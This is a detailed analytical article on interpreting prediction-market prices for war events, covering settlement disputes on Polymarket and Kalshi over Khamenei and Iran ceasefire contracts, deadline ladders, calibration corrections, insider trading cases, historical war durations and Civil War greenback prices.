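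Heavy trading doesn't necessarily make a price more reliable. In the markets they studied, Fan and colleagues classed 13.8% of the shares traded as probable wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth without changing what they own. After removing these trades, they found no sign that busier contracts gave earlier warning of events.

### What counts as the event

A contract pays according to its written rules, and Polymarket and Kalshi can settle the same event differently. When the rapper Cardi B danced on stage at the 2026 Super Bowl, Polymarket counted this as a "performance", while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

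On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome to a system called UMA, and anyone may challenge it. After a challenge, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote over 48 to 72 hours, and those who commit more tokens get more votes, according to Calcalist. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* cites Bloomberg reporting that nine accounts control more than half of the tokens used in these votes. Kalshi settles its own contracts.

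The first strikes on 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and both platforms had contracts on whether he would be "out". US law bars contracts on death, so Kalshi's rules made an exception if he left office solely because he died: shares would pay their last price before his death. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* reports that this price was 2 cents.

This exception changed what the price meant. Let q be the chance that he leaves office alive by the deadline and d the chance that he dies in office first. A Yes share pays $1 in the first case and its own last price, p, in the second. Its fair price is therefore

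p = q + d × p, or p = q ÷ (1 − d)

If he has a 2% chance of leaving alive and a 30% chance of dying, the share is worth less than 3 cents. A share that also paid in full for his death would be worth 32 cents. Kalshi's price therefore reflected almost none of the risk of assassination, although the contract's title did not mention the exception for death.

Many buyers seem to have misunderstood this. After the first reports of the strikes, Kalshi advertised a 68% chance that Khamenei was out, according to Tech Newsday's *Kalshi declines payouts on Iran leadership prediction market after Khamenei’s death* (2026). That price makes little sense unless buyers expected to be paid for his death. Kalshi later refunded all fees and reimbursed people who had bought at higher prices after the first strike. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports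 that on 2 March Kalshi asked to write the exception into its general rulebook.

Polymarket's contract had no such exception, and *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* describes it as settled at Yes. But Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported on 3 March that Polymarket had not yet paid out bets on the 28 February deadline. Traders had bet more than $115 million on that deadline and were still arguing about the timeline of the attack.

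Ceasefires are harder to define than deaths. Traders bet more than $170 million on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran, and when one was announced on 7 April, another dispute about settlement followed, as Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported the next day. In June, traders who had bet $345 million on a "permanent peace deal" disagreed about whether a new agreement was more than a temporary extension of the April ceasefire, which the rules excluded, according to The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*.

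Traders who bet on Yes pointed to official statements that military operations had ended permanently. Those who bet on No replied that nobody had signed a final document by the 15 June deadline and that the deal would reopen the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days. With voting still under way, more than 99% of the voting power had backed Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*.

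Trading continues during a dispute, when the price becomes a forecast of the vote. The wording can affect the price long before then:

price = P(event) × P(counts as Yes if it happens) + P(no event) × P(counts as Yes anyway)

Suppose there is a 60% chance of an agreement and, if one is reached, a 70% chance that voters would consider it permanent. If the contract cannot resolve to Yes without an agreement, it is worth 42 cents. Someone who read that price as the chance of an agreement would underestimate it by 18 percentage points.

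Ambiguous wording is common in contracts about wars. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examined 32 markets in which the press had reported suspected insider trading. In 14 of them, the rules were too ambiguous to establish when the event happened, often because of words like "strike" or "custody". A forecaster should therefore read the rules before looking at the price, and note what evidence they require and the deadline's exact hour and time zone.

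### Reading a ladder of deadlines

Polymarket listed 63 deadlines for a US strike on Iran, from 11 January to 31 December 2026, which together form a deadline ladder. A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so the later contract should never be cheaper. In the ladders that Fan and colleagues studied, a later contract was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one on only 0.6% of days.

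On 21 February, the contracts for 28 February, 31 March and 31 December traded at 0.20, 0.63 and 0.75. Subtracting each price from the next gives the chance that the strike would come in each period:

| Period | Chance of the strike in this period | Share of the 75% | Chance per day, if no strike yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 28 February | 20% | 27% | 3.1% |
| 1–31 March | 43% | 57% | 2.5% |
| April–December | 12% | 16% | 0.14% |
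| No strike by 31 December | 25% | | |

The price of the contract with the last deadline, 0.75, is the chance of a strike by that date. Dividing the price of a contract with an earlier deadline by 0.75 gives the chance that a strike would come by the earlier date, assuming it came by the last one. For 28 February, this is 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or 27%. The 28 February contract had a low price mainly because traders expected a later strike, but a reader who saw only that price could have concluded that they thought a strike was unlikely.

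The hazard rate (last column) fell sharply after March, which suggests traders expected the United States either to strike soon or to settle for something else.

To estimate the chance by a date between two deadlines, Fan and colleagues assume that the hazard rate is constant from one deadline to the next. Suppose these were the only three contracts and the question was about 7 March. The chance of no strike was 0.80 by 28 February and 0.37 by 31 March, which is 31 days later. Seven of those days had passed by 7 March, so

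chance of no strike by 7 March = 0.80 × (0.37 ÷ 0.80)^(7 ÷ 31) = 0.67

The chance of a strike by 7 March was therefore about 33%. Drawing a straight line between the two prices gives 30%, which is close enough for most purposes. Someone who looked only at the page for the next available contract might use its price instead, which gives 63%.

In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the research group Anti-Corruption Data Collective found large differences of this kind in 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025. The average price was 10 cents for contracts covering a single day, 25 cents for those covering up to a week, and 43 cents for longer ones.

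Prices also fall as time passes without the event. If 28 February had passed without it and traders had learned nothing else, the 31 March contract should have dropped from 63 cents to 0.43 ÷ 0.80, or 54 cents, and the December contract from 75 cents to 69. Both falls follow from the prices of 21 February, though a commentator might have reported them as growing hope of peace.

Nechepurenko measured this drift in 88 contracts that eventually settled at Yes. The score is the price change from the opening of trading until just before the event, divided by the change from the opening until settlement. A negative score means the price fell before the event. In recent contracts on military, diplomatic and corporate events, the median score was −0.55, or −0.34 after correcting for the expected effect of time. For formal regulatory decisions, the same correction removed almost all of the fall, from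 −0.21 to −0.02. These results are rough, because only 12 of the 88 scores stayed much the same when Nechepurenko slightly shifted the assumed time of the event.

The constant hazard rate is a simplifying assumption with limited evidence behind it. Nechepurenko rejected it for a mixture of recent contracts but not for formal regulatory decisions, the largest single type, with 22 cases. That pattern would arise if each type had its own constant rate. For military events, taking known dates into account is safer than assuming a constant rate. If negotiators are due to meet on 5 March, for instance, a strike on the 4th may be less likely than one on the 6th.

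A rate estimated from past contracts that resolved Yes is not a good substitute for the rate implied by the ladder. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) finds that half of the military and geopolitical events in its sample happened within 2.9 days of the contract's opening. At a constant rate, that is a 21% chance each day, about seven times what the Iran ladder implied. But the sample includes only contracts whose event happened, so the figure describes only how quickly those events came.

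### How much warning prices have given

Fan and colleagues tested these prices using all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to September 2026. From 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts, they identified 208 unscheduled events that happened, such as strikes, ceasefires and meetings. They dated each event by the first web report that satisfied the contract's rules. For comparison, they used 51 central-bank interest-rate decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance.

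For each event they followed the most heavily traded contract that settled at Yes, and checked whether it cost at least 50 cents beforehand:

| Time before the first report | Geopolitical events at 50 cents or more | Central-bank decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 98% |
| 1 day | 56% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 64% | |
| 1 minute | 78% | |

The 56% figure represents 109 of the 193 events that had a contract trading a day beforehand. Counting the other 15 events as missed would lower the figure to 52%. The seven-day figure covers only 132 events, because the contracts for the other 76 opened during the final week.

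Traders anticipated some kinds of events much better than others. A day ahead, the median price was only 0.32 for both military strikes (49 events) and ceasefires (22 events), compared with 0.76 for diplomatic measures or sanctions and 0.97 for meetings, calls and talks. Governments usually announce meetings, but they have good reason to hide the date of an attack. Central banks publish their timetables and usually hint at their decisions, so the comparison with them is useful mainly as a check on the method.

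The deadline also affected the price. A day before the event, the median price was 0.10 for contracts expiring within a day after it and 0.78 for those with at least 90 days left. To control for differences between events, the researchers compared contracts with different deadlines on the same event. Across 72 such events, the median was 0.43 for the nearest deadline and 0.72 for the farthest.

Early warnings could be wrong too. On 14 January, the contract for a strike on Iran by 31 January reached 0.78 but later settled at No. By 30 January, the contract for a strike by 28 February was near 0.60. It had fallen to 0.07 the day before the strike, which happened within that deadline.

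The study's event dates are accurate only to within hours. An AI agent searched for the first report of each event at least twice, and the researchers dropped events whose dates still differed by more than six hours or failed other checks. Some of the rise in prices during the last six hours may therefore be a response to earlier reports that the searches missed. The one-day figures are more reliable. For the 170 events on which the searches agreed to within an hour, the share priced at 50 cents or more was 58%, almost the same as for the full set.

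### Why high accuracy can hide low recall

In March 2025, Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before settlement, meaning that they were on the correct side of 50 cents in that share of markets. But 74% of its Yes/No markets settle at No, so someone who always predicted No would be right 74% of the time while missing every event that did happen.

Recall is the share of actual events that the forecast had given at least a 50% chance. Suppose 10 of 100 possible attacks take place, and a forecaster predicts two of those 10 and raises no false alarms. The forecaster is right in 92 of the 100 cases but has a recall of 20%.

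A week before the strike on Iran, 25 contracts from the ladder were still trading. All seven with deadlines before the strike were priced below 50 cents and settled at No. The other 18 settled at Yes, but only eight of them were priced above 50 cents, so recall was 44%. The day before the strike, only three of the 19 contracts that later settled at Yes were above 50 cents, so recall was 16%.

Prices can be accurate and still have low recall, since someone who correctly gives every crisis a 20% chance of war has a recall of zero. The 56% is only the share of events that a reader could have expected a day ahead. As with bond yields before past wars, a fair test must also count the cases in which nothing happened, which here are the contracts that settled at No.

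### Whether an event happens and when

Fan and colleagues do include the No outcomes in a second test, which separates whether an event happens from when it happens. They grouped 1,551 contracts into 338 ladders and used the 282 that had at least two recently traded deadlines on some day. This gave 12,573 "ladder-days" (one ladder's prices on one day).

The test uses the logarithm of the probability that the traders gave to what actually happened. On 21 February, using only the three contracts above, the probability of the actual outcome was 20%, which is 75% × 27%. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

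log₂(0.20) = log₂(0.75) + log₂(0.27), or −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

A score closer to zero is better. The first term measures the error about whether the strike would happen and the second measures the error about when, so most of the penalty here was for the date. The traders still knew something about the date. A forecaster who accepted the 75% chance of a strike but spread it over the rest of the year at a constant daily rate would have put the chance of a strike by 28 February at only 3%.

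The researchers compare the prices' forecast of whether an event will happen with the share of similar ladders whose event happened. They compare the forecast of when it will happen with the same constant daily rate that gives the 3%. Prices improved on the first benchmark by an average of 0.25 bits per ladder-day, where one bit means giving the actual outcome twice as much probability, and on the second by only 0.04 bits. Timing therefore made up 13% of the information in the prices.

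This share depends partly on the scoring method. A ladder has no timing score if its event never happens, and only a third of the ladder-days belonged to events that did happen. On those days alone, prices provided 0.11 bits of information about when the event would happen, still less than half of the 0.25 bits about whether it would. The timing gain is also uncertain, because its 95% interval includes zero. The 338 ladders concern only 45 separate conflicts or storylines, so there are far fewer independent cases than ladder-days.

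Days when the contract with the latest deadline traded at 50 cents or more provided 96% of the timing information. When traders thought an event unlikely, their prices predicted its date less accurately than a constant daily rate did. For 50 events, the researchers also estimated the expected date from prices the day before each event, using the first deadline whose contract cost at least 50 cents. For eight events, no contract reached that price. For the other 42, the median expected date was 18 days too late.

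### Warnings about the next seven days

A reader can estimate the chance of an event within the next seven days in two simple ways. One is to take the price of the first contract that expires at least seven days from now. The other is to calculate the chance from the whole ladder, as with 7 March above. Fan and colleagues compared the two methods, treating any figure of 50% or more as a warning. Of the 12,573 ladder-days, 494 (3.9%) were followed by an event within seven days.

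| | Single contract | Whole ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that were right | 24.1% | 44.5% |
| Share of the 494 days with a warning | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.033 |

The single contract gives more false alarms because it may have weeks left to run, so its price includes the chance of later events. These percentages imply that single contracts gave about 890 warnings, 215 of them right, and that the ladders gave about 210, 93 of them right. Readers who most want to avoid missing an attack might still prefer the single contract if they can tolerate about three false alarms for each correct warning.

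The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A constant forecast of 3.9% would have scored about 0.038. The ladder did slightly better, and the single contract did much worse. The price of a contract with a later deadline should therefore never be quoted as the chance of an event this week.

The ladder's advantage is smaller when both methods catch the same number of events. When each method's threshold is set to catch half of the events, 26.5% of the ladder's warnings are right, compared with 21.1% of the single contract's. A machine-learning model trained on other ladders did no better than the simple formula.

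### Correcting prices that are too close to 50%

Even when the rules and deadline are clear, a price of 70 cents may not mean a 70% chance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Prices of political contracts were too close to 50%. Likely events happened more often than their prices implied, and unlikely ones less often.

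Le describes the error with two numbers, a and b:

ln(p* ÷ (1 − p*)) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the price and p* is the corrected probability. The intercept, a, raises or lowers all the probabilities. If the slope, b, is above 1, the correction moves them away from 50%. When a is zero, the formula becomes

p* = p^b ÷ (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

For political contracts on Kalshi that were two days to a month from settlement, the slope b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents then corresponds to a probability of 0.70^1.83 ÷ (0.70^1.83 + 0.30^1.83), or about 83%, and a price of 30 cents to about 17%. For political contracts on Polymarket, b averaged 1.45.

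A smaller correction, with a slope of 1.2, is a cautious choice for wars because Le's political category includes elections and government policy and has no separate estimate for military strikes. The slope for contracts on the Trump administration ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 at different horizons, so prices were sometimes too extreme instead of too close to 50%. Many contracts also depend on the same event, which makes the estimates less certain than the number of trades suggests. In a model that allows for this, Le puts the political slope only about 0.11 above the average for all subjects.

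| Deadline | Price on 21 February | Corrected, b = 1.2 | Corrected, b = 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 7 March (interpolated) | 33% | 31% | 30% |
| 31 March | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| 31 December | 75% | 79% | 83% |

*The intercept is assumed to be zero.*

The correction would have improved the forecasts of a strike by the end of March and by the end of December, but worsened the forecast for 28 February. One strike can't show whether the correction is right on average. But Fan and colleagues found that traders were better at judging whether an event would happen than when, so it seems sensible to correct the later deadlines more than the nearest one. After any correction, a forecaster should check that the probabilities still rise from one deadline to the next.

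### Informed trading before the strike and the ceasefire

Some traders did seem to know the date. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six newly created accounts that made about $1.2 million in total from the 28 February contract, paying as little as 10 cents a share. It also describes an account called "Magamyman", which made about $553,000 after placing its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when prices implied a 17% chance of a strike. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found that between 05:00 and 06:00 GMT traders put large sums into bets on an attack, and the strikes began at 06:15.

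The White House denied that anyone close to President Trump had placed the bets, according to Michigan Public's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). Bloomberg reported that newly created accounts also made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on Iran around the April ceasefire. In May, IBTimes UK's *Insider Trading?* described nine anonymous accounts that had won 98% of their bets on the war and made $2.4 million.

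Timing alone can't prove that a trader had secret information. Thousands of accounts were betting on different dates, so some would have bought shortly before the event whichever date turned out to be right. But authorities have acted in similar cases. In April 2026 the CFTC brought a case against an American soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the fate of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Israel has charged a civilian and a reservist with using military secrets to bet on Polymarket.

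The Anti-Corruption Data Collective looked at bets of at least $2,500 on outcomes priced at 35 cents or less. Across all of Polymarket, 14% of these bets won, but in military markets 52% did. The group notes that chance or mispricing could also produce such results. The bets are also not independent, because one strike can settle many contracts. The 28 February strike settled 18 contracts that had been trading a week earlier, so a few surprise attacks could account for much of the 52%.

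Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets and flagged 210,718 account-market pairs as suspicious. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in abnormal profits. However, profitability was one of the five criteria for flagging them, so the high win rate is partly a result of how they were selected. Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *ForesightFlow* that profitability can be measured only after the event, so the screen can't warn anyone beforehand.

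Fan and colleagues tested whether trading activity could have provided a warning of events. They estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% of regular traders had real skill at betting on dates. Adding recent purchases by skilled, new and very large accounts to a forecast based on prices alone never meaningfully improved predictions of whether an event would happen within one or three days.

That result is consistent with insiders having traded before the strike on Iran, because the test samples the market only once a day, at midnight GMT. The surge that Overton and Pan describe began five hours after the midnight sample and lasted about an hour. Someone with secret information has good reason to wait, since plans can change and early buying would raise the price. Quartz reports that Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has called such trades "sort of an inevitability" and said they have "a lot of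 benefits". They were of little benefit to people reading the market before this strike, because the price still implied only a 17% chance about an hour before the news.

A low price on a contract with a near deadline is weak evidence that an attack is not about to happen, especially when a small group is making the decision in secret. A sudden jump without public news deserves more attention, particularly if contracts with several near deadlines jump at once. But the new price already includes what other traders have inferred from the jump, and some of the buying may come from people copying a trade that looked informed. Raising a probability estimate above that price to allow for insiders would count the same information twice.

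## Estimating when a war will end, and how well markets have done it

The prices of contracts on a ceasefire by successive deadlines show how long traders expect a war to last. The lengths of earlier wars give a second estimate, which a forecaster can use to check those prices, or as a starting point when no contract exists.

### How long wars last

Of the wars between states since 1946, 26% ended within 30 days and another 25% within a year, according to *How Does It End?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS from early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The wars that ended within 30 days lasted eight days on average. Those that continued past a year lasted more than a decade on average, often as sporadic clashes.

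Wars look shorter in the Correlates of War dataset than in the CSIS figures. freerangestats.info's *Durations of wars* (2026) used the dataset to study wars between states that began between 1823 and 2003, and found a median length of 139 days and a mean of 408. The shortest was the four-day "Football War" between Honduras and El Salvador in 1969, and the longest was the main phase of the Vietnam War, at 3,734 days. Wars did not become noticeably longer or shorter over the period. About 67% lasted at least 74 days, and half of those lasted more than 261 days. That means only about a third of all the wars lasted more than 261 days, while almost half of those in the CSIS figures lasted more than a year.

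Much of this gap probably comes from how a war's end is defined. CSIS used data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which treats a conflict as over only when an active year is followed by one with fewer than 25 battle deaths. Border clashes that kill 30 people a year can therefore keep a war classified as active long after the main armies have stopped fighting. The Correlates of War figures are a better guide to when large-scale fighting will stop, and the UCDP figures to when the killing will stop almost entirely.

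### Why the monthly chance of an ending falls

Suppose 100 wars start on the same day and end at the rates CSIS reports. In the first month 26 end, so the hazard rate is 26%. Another 25 of the remaining 74 end over the next 11 months. If the monthly hazard rate in that period is a constant h, then

74 × (1 − h)¹¹ = 49

which makes h about 3.7%. The other 49 wars last more than a decade on average, or at least another nine years. That implies a monthly chance of about 1 ÷ 108, or 0.9%.

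A forecaster who assumes a constant chance can match one part of this record but not the rest:

| | Record | Constant 26% a month | Constant 5.8% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in the first month | 26% | 26% | 6% |
| Ends within a year | 51% | 97% | 51% |
| Ends in the second year, if still going | about 10% | 97% | 51% |

Assuming that wars keep ending at their first-month rate makes long wars look almost impossible. A rate fitted to the first year understates the chance of a quick ending at the start and greatly overstates the chance that an old war will end soon.

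The hazard rate can fall even if no war becomes harder to end. Suppose half of the 100 wars are limited clashes, each with a 50% chance of ending in any month, and half are struggles over territory or survival, each with a 1% chance.

| Month | Limited clashes still going | Long struggles still going | Chance that a surviving war ends this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 49.5 | 17.4% |
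| 4 | 6.3 | 48.5 | 6.6% |
| 7 | 0.8 | 47.1 | 1.8% |
| 13 | 0.01 | 44.3 | 1.0% |

By the seventh month almost all the limited clashes are over, so nearly every surviving war is a long struggle. The average chance of ending has therefore fallen by more than 90%, even though each war's own chance hasn't changed. A forecaster who can tell on the first day which kind of war has begun should use the rate for that kind, because the war's age mainly helps forecasters who can't tell.

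Real wars may also become easier or harder to end as they go on. In civil wars, according to ETH Board's *Why conflict parties cease fighting*, the chance of a ceasefire falls and then takes about four years on average to rise again. A ceasefire is also more likely when a new leader comes to power.

Assuming that a war has the same chance of ending each day affects the range of a forecast as well as its central estimate. For a war that has lasted 74 days, the Correlates of War record gives a median total length of 261 days and an 80% range of 95 to 1,752 days. With a constant daily chance and the same median, half of the remaining wars would end every 187 days, and the top of the range would be about 695 days. The forecaster would miss a one-in-ten chance that the war lasts almost five years or more.

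Assuming a falling hazard rate does not necessarily improve estimates of timing drawn from event contracts. Fan and colleagues also compared Polymarket prices with a benchmark that learned from other conflicts how quickly events usually happen, so its daily chance could rise or fall. It predicted event dates even less accurately than a constant daily chance did. Their sample includes strikes and meetings as well as ceasefires, and the benchmark counts time from the day of the forecast. Unlike a war's age, a contract's age may carry very little information.

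### Pauses, ceasefires, peace agreements and trade

The end of a war can mean any of four events. A pause stops the fighting for a short, fixed time, perhaps for a holiday or to let civilians leave. In a ceasefire, the two sides agree to stop fighting without settling what they were fighting about. A peace agreement settles the dispute, at least formally. Trade is restored when ships, pipelines and payments work normally again.

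These events can be months or years apart. The armistice of 11 November 1918 stopped the fighting on the Western Front, but Germany did not sign the Treaty of Versailles until the following June, and the Allies kept up their naval blockade until July. A ceasefire may be enough for share prices, but oil buyers care more about shipping. A month after the US–Iran ceasefire of April 2026, a contract on normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz by 15 May still cost less than 2 cents.

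Many wars end without a ceasefire. In the CSIS figures, 44% of the wars that ended within a month ended through a ceasefire or peace agreement, and 24% of those that ended later in the first year ended through a ceasefire. Applied to the 100 invented wars, those shares give about 11 wars in the first month and six in the next eleven months. The other 34 wars that ended within the year ended in other ways, such as a victory or a gradual decline in the fighting. A contract that pays only for a ceasefire could settle at No in all 34, so its fair price can be far below the chance that the war ends.

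Longer-term records give a similar picture. HCSS's *How wars end* (2022), from a research centre in The Hague, counts 63 wars between states from 1946 to 2005 and finds that only 21% had a decisive outcome. Sweijs and Bertolini, in *How Wars End*, a summary of that research, put the share that ended in a ceasefire at almost a third and the share that ended in a peace agreement at about a sixth. That leaves roughly 30% in which the fighting stopped without either. When civil wars are included, 40% of wars end without a formal agreement, according to CSIS's *Peace, Ceasefire, or Stalemate?*

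### How often the fighting stays stopped

Sweijs and Bertolini also report that four in ten peace agreements negotiated between 1975 and 2018 broke down. Abroad Review's *How do wars end* counts 52 wars between states from 1946 to 2023, with 72 endings, 39 military and 33 diplomatic. If the 20 extra endings were all pauses after which fighting resumed, at least 28% of the endings did not last.

Ceasefires probably fail more often than peace agreements, because they leave the dispute unsettled. The most complete record covers civil wars. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 conflicts across 66 countries between 1989 and 2020, or about 20 per conflict. If each conflict had only one final ceasefire, no more than one in 20 could have been the last. These figures don't give a failure rate, because the list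 includes one-sided declarations and truces meant to be short, and a government fighting several rebel groups can have a final ceasefire with each. But they do show that a ceasefire announcement in a civil war is usually a poor sign that the war is over.

Researchers know little about how long ceasefires last. PRIO's *Ceasefires in the Time of COVID-19* says that knowledge of when and whether they work is limited, and *Muddying the Waters* finds little systematic research on their durability. The second paper argues that ceasefires in civil wars break down faster when the rebels are only one part of a wider and more complicated opposition to the government.

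The war in Gaza had two ceasefires in 2025. The first began on 19 January and lasted 58 days, until Israel resumed large-scale bombing on 18 March. The second took effect on 10 October. Someone who correctly forecast a ceasefire by the end of January would still have been wrong to treat it as the end of the war.

A forecast of lasting calm therefore needs both the chance of an agreement and the chance that it lasts. If the chance of an agreement by the deadline is 50%, and 60% of agreements last, the chance of a lasting agreement is 30%. The 60% comes from peace agreements, so it is probably too high for a ceasefire announced in the middle of a battle.

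### Greenbacks in the American Civil War

Currency and bond prices responded to war news long before event contracts existed. In 1862 the Union government began issuing paper dollars, called greenbacks, that holders could not exchange for gold at the Treasury. People hoped to exchange them one for one for gold dollars after the war. A longer and costlier war made that less likely, so greenbacks lost value against gold when the Union's prospects worsened.

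Willard, Guinnane and Rosen (1996), in *Turning Points in the Civil War*, used the daily gold price of greenbacks to find out which events had changed people's expectations at the time. They let the prices pick the dates, then looked in newspapers and histories for an explanation. Their equation is

ln(price today) = constant + weighted sum of ln(price) on the previous 12 days + γ × D

where D is 0 before a chosen date and 1 from that date on. They tried one date after another and kept those at which the shift, γ, was most clearly different from zero. They were looking for changes that lasted at least 50 trading days, so that a rumour that moved the price for an afternoon would not count. The dates are accurate to about four days either way.

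| Turning point | Immediate shift | News at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 1862 | −0.4% | Battle of Antietam; Emancipation Proclamation |
| 8 January 1863 | −1.4% | Proposal to issue $300 million more greenbacks |
| 6 July 1863 | +1.6% | Union victories at Gettysburg and Vicksburg |
| 27 August 1863 | −0.6% | Unknown |
| 12 July 1864 | +4.8% | Confederate army under Early retreats; Treasury secretary meets bankers |
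| 24 August 1864 | +0.4% | Rumours that Lincoln had agreed to a peace conference |
| 8 March 1865 | +2.6% | Unknown |

The immediate shifts look small, but they build up over time because the price depends heavily on recent prices. Willard and colleagues' long-run effects are 20 times as large, or 31% for July 1863. That multiple assumes nothing else happens, and it is sensitive to the weights on past prices. If the weights added up to 0.93 instead of 0.95, the July 1863 effect would be 22%. The greenback actually rose about 13% within a few days of the news from Gettysburg and Vicksburg.

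Traders judged the Emancipation Proclamation's effect on the length of the war better than at least one newspaper did. The New York Herald expected the South to give up the rebellion rather than risk the upheaval of emancipation. Greenbacks fell, probably because the proclamation ended hopes of a negotiated settlement and pointed to a more expensive war. The war lasted another two and a half years.

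The August 1864 rise is less impressive, since it seems to have followed a rumour of peace more than seven months before the main Confederate army surrendered. The list has no separate date for the fall of Atlanta on 2 September 1864, which many historians consider decisive. This may be because the method has trouble separating two shifts only nine days apart. For the same reason, it is impossible to tell how much of the September 1862 drop was due to Antietam.

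It is also easy to find an event to match each date, because a war produces news every day and a margin of four days either way gives a researcher more than a week of headlines to choose from. Willard and colleagues leave two of their seven dates unexplained, which suggests that they did not force a match. The January 1863 date concerns the money supply, so the greenback was not purely a measure of the war.

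Weidenmier (2002), in *Turning Points in the U.S. Civil War*, applied the same kind of test to Confederate notes and found different turning points from those in the Union currency. If the two currencies had tracked only the odds of a Union victory, the same news would have moved them in opposite directions at the same time. But communication was slow and each government had its own financial troubles, so a price from only one side can give a misleading history of the war.

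The well-timed bets on Iran in 2026 had a precedent in the greenback market, where some traders had inside information. Willard and colleagues quote an 1870 account of an official's private secretary who received war news 20 hours before the public and telegraphed his broker to buy or sell.

### Currencies and bonds in the world wars

During the First World War, currency traders followed casualty figures. *Military casualties and exchange rates during the First World War* extends earlier work by the economist George Hall to the Eastern Front, using new data on soldiers killed, wounded and captured. In the war's early years, exchange rates responded to losses on both fronts. From the autumn of 1916, traders seemed to believe that only the Western Front would decide the war.

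They were right about where the war would end. But from late 1916 they paid little attention to the east, where Russia's war effort collapsed in 1917, freeing German troops for the offensives of 1918. Traders can price a war's outcome correctly while giving too little weight to events that affect when it ends.

Bruno Frey and Marcel Kucher studied German and Austrian government bonds that traded in Switzerland during the Second World War. Bond prices reacted clearly to the outbreak of war in 1939 but not to Germany's capitulation in 1945. The market didn't necessarily fail, because by May 1945 everyone could see that Germany was about to lose. A forecaster therefore can't expect prices to jump when a war ends.

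None of these prices shows when traders expected peace. A greenback worth 60 cents in gold could mean that they expected either a short war and partial repayment or a long war and full repayment. Event contracts with deadlines remove that ambiguity, but they require a definition of peace, which can itself be ambiguous.

### Ukraine from deadline to deadline

Polymarket traders bet on whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire by set deadlines, several of which passed without one. The contract for a ceasefire by the end of May 2025 settled at No, according to Orrery's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire before June?*. The contract for a ceasefire during 2025 also settled at No, after 36,279 traders had traded $66 million on it, according to Struct's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire in 2025*. The 2025 contract required an official agreement to halt the fighting, even if the halt was to begin later,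 and excluded humanitarian pauses.

It was also hard to tell which news mattered for the 2025 contract. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 language models trade the contract for 50 days. In October, many of them bought Yes shares after headlines about American intelligence helping Kyiv strike Russian energy sites, but the price hardly moved. The price rose on 17 and 18 October, and models that had bought in time made money, though they would have lost it if they had held the shares until the end of the year.

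Early in 2026, forecasters put the chance of a ceasefire that year at 45%. Economist Writing Every Day's *Iran on Markets, Markets on Iran* (2026) calls these odds surprisingly high, and its author thought most of the year's political odds were too high.

On 2 May 2026, the contract for a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire by 31 May was priced at 6%, according to Orrery's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire by May 31, 2026?* *Understanding the Market Response to the Russia-Ukraine Ceasefire Announcement* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price had slipped to 5.2% two days later, even though President Putin had just announced a temporary ceasefire. On 8 May, President Trump announced that both sides had agreed to a three-day ceasefire from 9 to 11 May, around Russia's Victory Day. The contract's rules required only "a publicly announced and mutually agreed halt in military engagement". By the morning of 9 May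 the price was 99.95%, according to *Victory Day Delivers* (Fi, 2026), an automated commentary on a traders' forum. The archive Polyguana lists the contract as settled at Yes.

Orrery also lists a contract with the same title and deadline that settled at No, so comparing the two by title alone would give contradictory results on whether a ceasefire happened.

A newer series of contracts, Polymarket's *Russia x Ukraine Ceasefire by...?*, has a stricter rule that a ceasefire must take effect by the contract's deadline and last at least ten days without a break. A third series was about a "ceasefire agreement", and ClearMarket's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire agreement by December 31, 2026?* gives its prices in early June.

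| What had to happen | Deadline in 2026 | Price | Outcome by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt of any length | 31 May | 6% on 2 May | Yes |
| Ceasefire lasting ten days | 31 May | 3% in mid-May | No |
| | 30 June | 8% in mid-May | No |
| | 31 October | 22% in mid-May, 8% in late August | No |
| | 31 December | 33% in mid-May, 16% in late August | Open |
| Ceasefire agreement | 30 June | 5% in early June | No |
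| | 31 October | 30% in early June | No |
| | 31 December | 49% in early June | Open |

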